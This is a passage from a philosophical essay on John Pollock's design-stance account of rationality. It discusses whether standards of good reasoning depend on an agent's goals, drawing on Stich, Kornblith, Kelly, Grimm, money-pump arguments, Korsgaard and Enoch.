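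Designers do have a general reason to include some monitoring. As Pollock says of a tennis stroke, monitoring lets you correct what you are doing while you are still doing it. But it takes resources, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the job. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 sorting decisions a day and gets 50 of them wrong. Checking every decision would catch 40 of the mistakes and cost 50 cents a check, or $500 a day. This is worthwhile if each mistake costs $20, since checking then prevents $800 in losses, but not if each mistake costs $10, since it then prevents only $400.

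*The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* also raises a question that is awkward for the condition. People sometimes believe things because they want them to be true. Why not build an agent that can't do this, by making its norms into laws it can't break? Pollock writes that there may be a good answer but that he doesn't know it. Such an agent would have nothing to correct, so its designers could leave out monitoring. Its thinking would then fall outside rationality, as human vision does, even though it never committed a fallacy.

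Pollock came closer to an answer in *Irrationality and cognition* (2008), where he argues that people can form irrational beliefs because they are "reflexive cognizers", meaning that they can reason about their own thinking and redirect it. Someone can decide to recheck a calculation, or to stop reading about a disease because the subject upsets him. An agent can misuse this ability, but can also use it to break its usual rules for good reasons. For example, a doctor who knows that she worries too much about her own children might ask a colleague to diagnose her son's cough rather than trust her own diagnosis.

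This explains why a flexible agent can go wrong, but not why it would go wrong as often as people do. Pollock traces human irrationality to a general difficulty in overriding built-in shortcuts. Engineers could presumably make such shortcuts easier to override.

### Judging an architecture and judging an act

The neutral standard ranks whole architectures, but people usually apply the word "irrational" to a particular belief, inference or decision. One way to connect the two is to rank architectures by their success and call an inference rational if it follows the norms of a highly ranked architecture.

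Pollock uses an example to show that a belief's justification might depend on the believer's cognitive architecture. The thought that 312,642 redheads live in New Zealand pops into Jones's head. He has no reason to believe it, so he isn't justified in believing it, even if he has no reason to doubt it. But Pollock imagines an agent that controls its beliefs better and never picks them up at random. It might be reasonable for that agent to trust any belief it found itself with until it had a reason not to. Pollock finds it hard to see how such an architecture would be inferior to the human one.

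The difficulty with this two-stage approach is that an architecture can succeed through unreasonable beliefs. Suppose half of all patients normally survive an illness, but six in ten survive if they are certain that they will. Designers who cared only about survival would build agents that became certain of surviving whenever they fell ill. Of 1,000 such agents, 400 would be wrong and die. If the agents corrected their beliefs to fit the evidence, 500 would die.

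The designers should therefore stop reasoning from overriding this belief. But Pollock says it is characteristic of rationality for reasoning to have overall control. So by his account, the architecture that does better at its design goal is less rational. This is true even if giving reasoning control is usually the best policy, because an architecture that did so except in cases of this illness would be more successful than one that always did.

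Luck is another reason why good reasoning and success don't always go together. An agent that reasons impeccably about a valley full of excellent decoys may never find the real radar station. Pollock himself insists that the norms an agent follows can refer only to its internal states, because no system of cognition can respond directly to whether its methods are reliable. An architecture's success depends on what happens in the world, so an agent can't use it as a norm while thinking, though engineers can use it to choose between architectures.

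In *Rational cognition in OSCAR*, Pollock warns that a measure of rational thinking would presuppose standards for individual cognitive acts. This counts against the two-stage approach too. He also doubts that anyone could produce such a measure. When an agent helps people think, we want each conclusion and decision to be rational. Someone who asks whether a bridge is safe needs good reasoning about that bridge, and knowing that the adviser does well on average doesn't help them much.

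A robot warrior doesn't raise this problem of circularity, since anyone can see whether it has destroyed the station. But this measure doesn't evaluate the robot's inferences. If the robot mistakes a barn for the station and a gust of wind blows it into the real one, the mission is a complete success. Over 1,000 missions, though, a habit of mistaking barns for radar stations would lower the success rate, and the engineers would want to fix it for the same reason they would want to fix a leaking fuel tank.

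### Norms as facts about an agent

In *Irrationality and cognition*, Pollock describes the theory of rationality as a descriptive theory of contingent features of a cognitive architecture. Rationality seems normative, he argues, because we tend to want to correct violations of its norms when we detect them. In *Epistemology*, his 2008 interview answers, he calls this tendency "a purely descriptive fact about human cognition". He explains that people do treat these norms as norms, which is different from saying that they should.

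This account is generic in the sense that it extends easily to other agents, since any agent might have know-how for thinking and a tendency to correct its departures from it. But it provides no way to criticise the know-how itself. Suppose the earlier agent, with its built-in rule for inferring P from "if P then Q" and "Q", feels uneasy whenever it fails to draw this inference and goes back to draw it. On Pollock's later account, the rule is then a norm for that agent in just the way that modus ponens is a norm for us.

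Even in people, a tendency to correct oneself doesn't always carry authority. A man who feels compelled to count the stairs may start again from the bottom whenever he loses count, and still think the counting is silly.

Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, discusses people who may have a bad rule of reasoning of this kind. He considers the view that a rule is justified if people still accept it and the inferences it allows after adjusting each to fit the other. Many gamblers think that in craps a seven becomes more likely each time the dice fail to show one, although with fair dice the probability is one in six on every throw. Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that some people still accept this principle after reflecting on an explicit statement of it. Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks also endorsed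 versions of it.

Pollock defended human competence in the card test on the grounds that people see their mistake once someone explains it. The gamblers might see theirs too, after a good enough lesson in probability. Stich admits that whether they would is an empirical question, but argues that the mere possibility of someone who never saw the mistake is a problem for Pollock, who would have to say that such a person was reasoning competently.

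Stich, like Pollock, compares reasoning with language, but he is interested in a difference between them. Most people think one language is about as good as another, and that you should use the one people around you understand. Few think the same about ways of reasoning. Pollock's comparison with grammar explains how people can follow norms they can't state, but not why some norms of reasoning would be better than others.

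The design stance could supply that explanation. A descriptive theory would identify an agent's norms, and a ranking of architectures would show how useful those norms were. The two parts of Pollock's view are compatible, but together they imply only that the agent has certain norms and that those norms are useful. They don't imply that an agent with less useful norms is irrational when it follows them.

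### Stich and Kornblith

Stich (1990), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, asks what distinguishes good reasoning from bad, and rejects the most widely accepted answers. A summary of two chapters, Stich (1991), identifies two of the accounts he attacks. One relies on ordinary notions such as justification, and the other on truth. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When we compare ways of thinking, we want to know which ones are better for people to use.
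2. The fact that our ordinary standards count a belief as justified gives people a reason to want it only if they value meeting those standards.
3. True beliefs, likewise, are worth having only if people value them for their own sake or as a means to something else.
4. People have little reason to value true beliefs in either way.
5. So we should judge a way of thinking by how well it gets its users the things they value for their own sake.
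6. People value different things, so one way of thinking can be better for one person and worse for another.

He supports the fourth step with the story of Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7.45. Harry catches it, the plane crashes and he dies. If he had wrongly believed that it left at 8.45, he would have missed it and lived. The story shows that a true belief can be disastrous, but it gives Harry no way to do better, because he can't tell in advance which false beliefs would save him.

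*The normativity of truth in cognitive evaluation* (2014) defends Stich's position. Labinaz (2015), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, disputes both Stich's dismissal of truth and his relativism. Stich and Pollock both judge ways of thinking by their practical results, but Pollock judges those results by the design goal, while Stich judges them by the users' values and doesn't expect to find a neutral standard.

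Hilary Kornblith replied in a 1993 paper, "Epistemic Normativity". He accepts for the sake of argument that we should judge ways of thinking by what people value, and argues that truth matters to everyone even so:

1. To find out which way of thinking will get you what you value, you have to weigh its costs and benefits against those of the alternatives.
2. If your beliefs about the costs and benefits are unreliable, you will probably choose badly.
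3. So whatever you value, you have a reason to want reliable beliefs when you weigh things up.
4. Almost any fact could turn out to matter to the weighing.
5. So everyone who values anything has a reason to want a way of thinking that generally leads to true beliefs.

For example, suppose a woman cares only about being cheerful and is wondering whether to ignore bad news from now on. If she already ignores bad news, she won't take account of the unpaid bills that would make her miserable later. So she needs an accurate view of her life to decide whether to ignore bad news.

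Kornblith's conclusion is stronger than Pollock's claim about "many" design goals, because it covers anyone who values anything. From the design stance, the first step of his argument is the weakest, because the agent that has a way of thinking needn't be the one that compares it with others. Engineers designing a door guard need reliable beliefs to compare the options well, but the guard itself may need hardly any. Natural selection produced foxes without anyone comparing designs. Even the cheerful woman might think carefully once, conclude that ignorance would suit her, and take a pill that stopped her noticing bad news. Kornblith could answer that her circumstances will change and she will have to think again. That is true of most people, but not of a robot with one short mission.

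Thomas Kelly (2003) objects to the idea that rational belief is a matter of serving the believer's goals. If a friend tells you how a film ends when you were hoping not to find out, you still have a reason to believe her, even though the belief serves none of your goals and frustrates one of them.

Defenders of the instrumental view can say that a general habit of believing good evidence serves your goals, even if it doesn't on this occasion. But a habit with an exception for film endings would serve them slightly better. Someone with that habit would still be ignoring the evidence if he refused to believe his friend. The instrumental view has the same difficulty with the patients, whose false confidence made them more likely to survive.

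Stephen Grimm (2009) observes that we can criticise a belief as careless even if nothing depends on it, as when someone jumps to a conclusion about how many pebbles are in a jar. This criticism is hard to explain if true beliefs matter only as a means to what the believer values. Grimm suggests that we make it because people depend on each other for information, and a matter that is trivial to one person may be important to another. This is a plausible reason for people to hold each other to a common standard, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that never shared its beliefs with anyone.

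Even if Kornblith's argument succeeds, the resulting standard would be neutral only because every goal supports it, so its authority would still come from goals. Kelly's example suggests that we already judge individual beliefs by a standard that doesn't depend on goals. Philosophers have tried to explain such standards in at least two ways, one based on coherence and the other on what it is to be an agent.

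### Does coherence depend on goals?

A coherence requirement says that an agent's beliefs, preferences or intentions must fit together. In discussing Pollock's norms, Hitchcock gives the example of someone who believes that at least one of two statements is true and that the first is false. That person should either accept the second or give up one of the original beliefs. This requirement doesn't refer to what the person wants, so it would apply to a robot warrior as much as to a philosopher.

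The best-known argument for coherent preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers jazz to opera, opera to folk music and folk music to jazz. It has $30 and a ticket for a folk concert, and will always pay $1 to swap a ticket for one it prefers. A dealer sells it an opera ticket, then a jazz ticket, then the original folk ticket, each time taking its current ticket and $1. The agent now has its original ticket and $27, and after 30 swaps it will have that ticket and no money.

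The main reply is that an agent could foresee this. Suppose it knows that the dealer will make at most these three offers and will leave if the agent refuses one. It also knows that if it accepted the jazz ticket, it would then pay for the folk ticket, which it likes less than opera. So it buys the opera ticket, refuses the jazz ticket and keeps $29. It prefers this outcome to what it had at the start.

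Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that foresight isn't always enough. Suppose the dealer will visit three times, whatever the agent does, and will always offer the ticket it prefers to the one it has. On the last visit, the agent will swap. So on the second visit, if it has the opera ticket, it will end up with jazz if it refuses and folk if it accepts. It prefers folk, so it accepts. The same reasoning leads it to accept on the first visit, and it finishes with its original ticket and $27.

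Losing the money is bad, presumably, because the agent could have used it for something it wanted. A robot built to give $30 to ticket dealers would achieve its goal by losing the money. If the loss is what makes circular preferences irrational, then the requirement to avoid them depends on the agent's goals. Some philosophers say instead that the money pump only illustrates a conflict already present in the preferences. The requirement would then be independent of goals, but the money pump would no longer be an argument for it, and someone who saw nothing wrong with circular preferences would need another reason to avoid them.

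Coherence is also a strange basis for ranking architectures, because ranking by coherence alone would put some of the least capable agents first. The door guard has so few beliefs that it can hardly contradict itself, while a planner with thousands of beliefs about a city almost certainly contradicts itself somewhere. The agent that believes only tautologies, which Pollock used against measures of true belief, is perfectly consistent. Comparing only agents with equally rich beliefs would avoid this problem, but the ranking would then give no credit for having rich beliefs.

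### Standards that come with being an agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard looks for the source of rational requirements in agency itself. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she uses the example of a house. Houses are for shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad house, whatever its builder wanted. Korsgaard calls this kind of standard constitutive, because it follows from what the thing is. She argues that action has such standards too. To act, rather than merely have an impulse turn into a movement, you have to unify yourself as the author of what you do. She thinks this commits every agent to certain principles of practical reason. People can still act badly, just as a house can have a leaking roof and still be a house.

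Pollock's definition of a cognitive agent suggests a simpler standard of the same kind. If a system's beliefs never responded to its surroundings, or it always chose the action it expected to dislike most, we would hardly say that it was running the doxastic-conative loop. Every cognitive agent has to avoid these failures to some extent, whatever its design goal. But the reflex agent that guards a door would meet this standard too, so the standard gives no reason to prefer an agent that can also reason and make long-range plans.

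Pollock suggests a more demanding constitutive view in his discussion of concepts, on which a thought is about redness partly because the thinker's norms allow a defeasible inference from an object's looking red to its being red. An agent whose norms didn't allow this inference would lack the concept of redness rather than reason badly about redness. The norm would therefore apply to any agent with the concept, whatever its goals. But Pollock accepts that it is contingent which concepts humans use. An agent with slightly different concepts could follow slightly different norms without breaking any of its own.

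David Enoch raises a similar problem for agency in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He asks why anyone should be an agent, even if there are standards that all agents must meet. One could instead be a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. Similarly, checkmate is the aim of chess, but you have a reason to pursue it only if you have a reason to play.

The usual answer is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is already an agent. Enoch doesn't think this is enough, because if you found yourself in a game of chess that you couldn't leave, you might still have no reason to care about winning.

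Pollock's question becomes practical when someone is deciding what to build. An automatic door closer, for example, might have a light beam across the doorway and a motor that shuts the door when nothing interrupts the beam. The device has no beliefs, likes or dislikes, so Pollock would call it neither rational nor irrational. But it might achieve its design goal more reliably than any planner, and use less electricity.

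The door closer can't ask why it should be an agent, so the reply that anyone who asks is already deliberating doesn't apply to it. Its engineer has to be an agent to consider whether to replace it with one, but that doesn't give her a reason to do so. If the door only has to stay shut when nobody is using it, she should probably leave the closer as it is. If the system also has to admit residents, keep out burglars and deal with a stranger who claims that the building is on fire, those extra tasks may give her a reason to replace the closer with something that has beliefs and plans.
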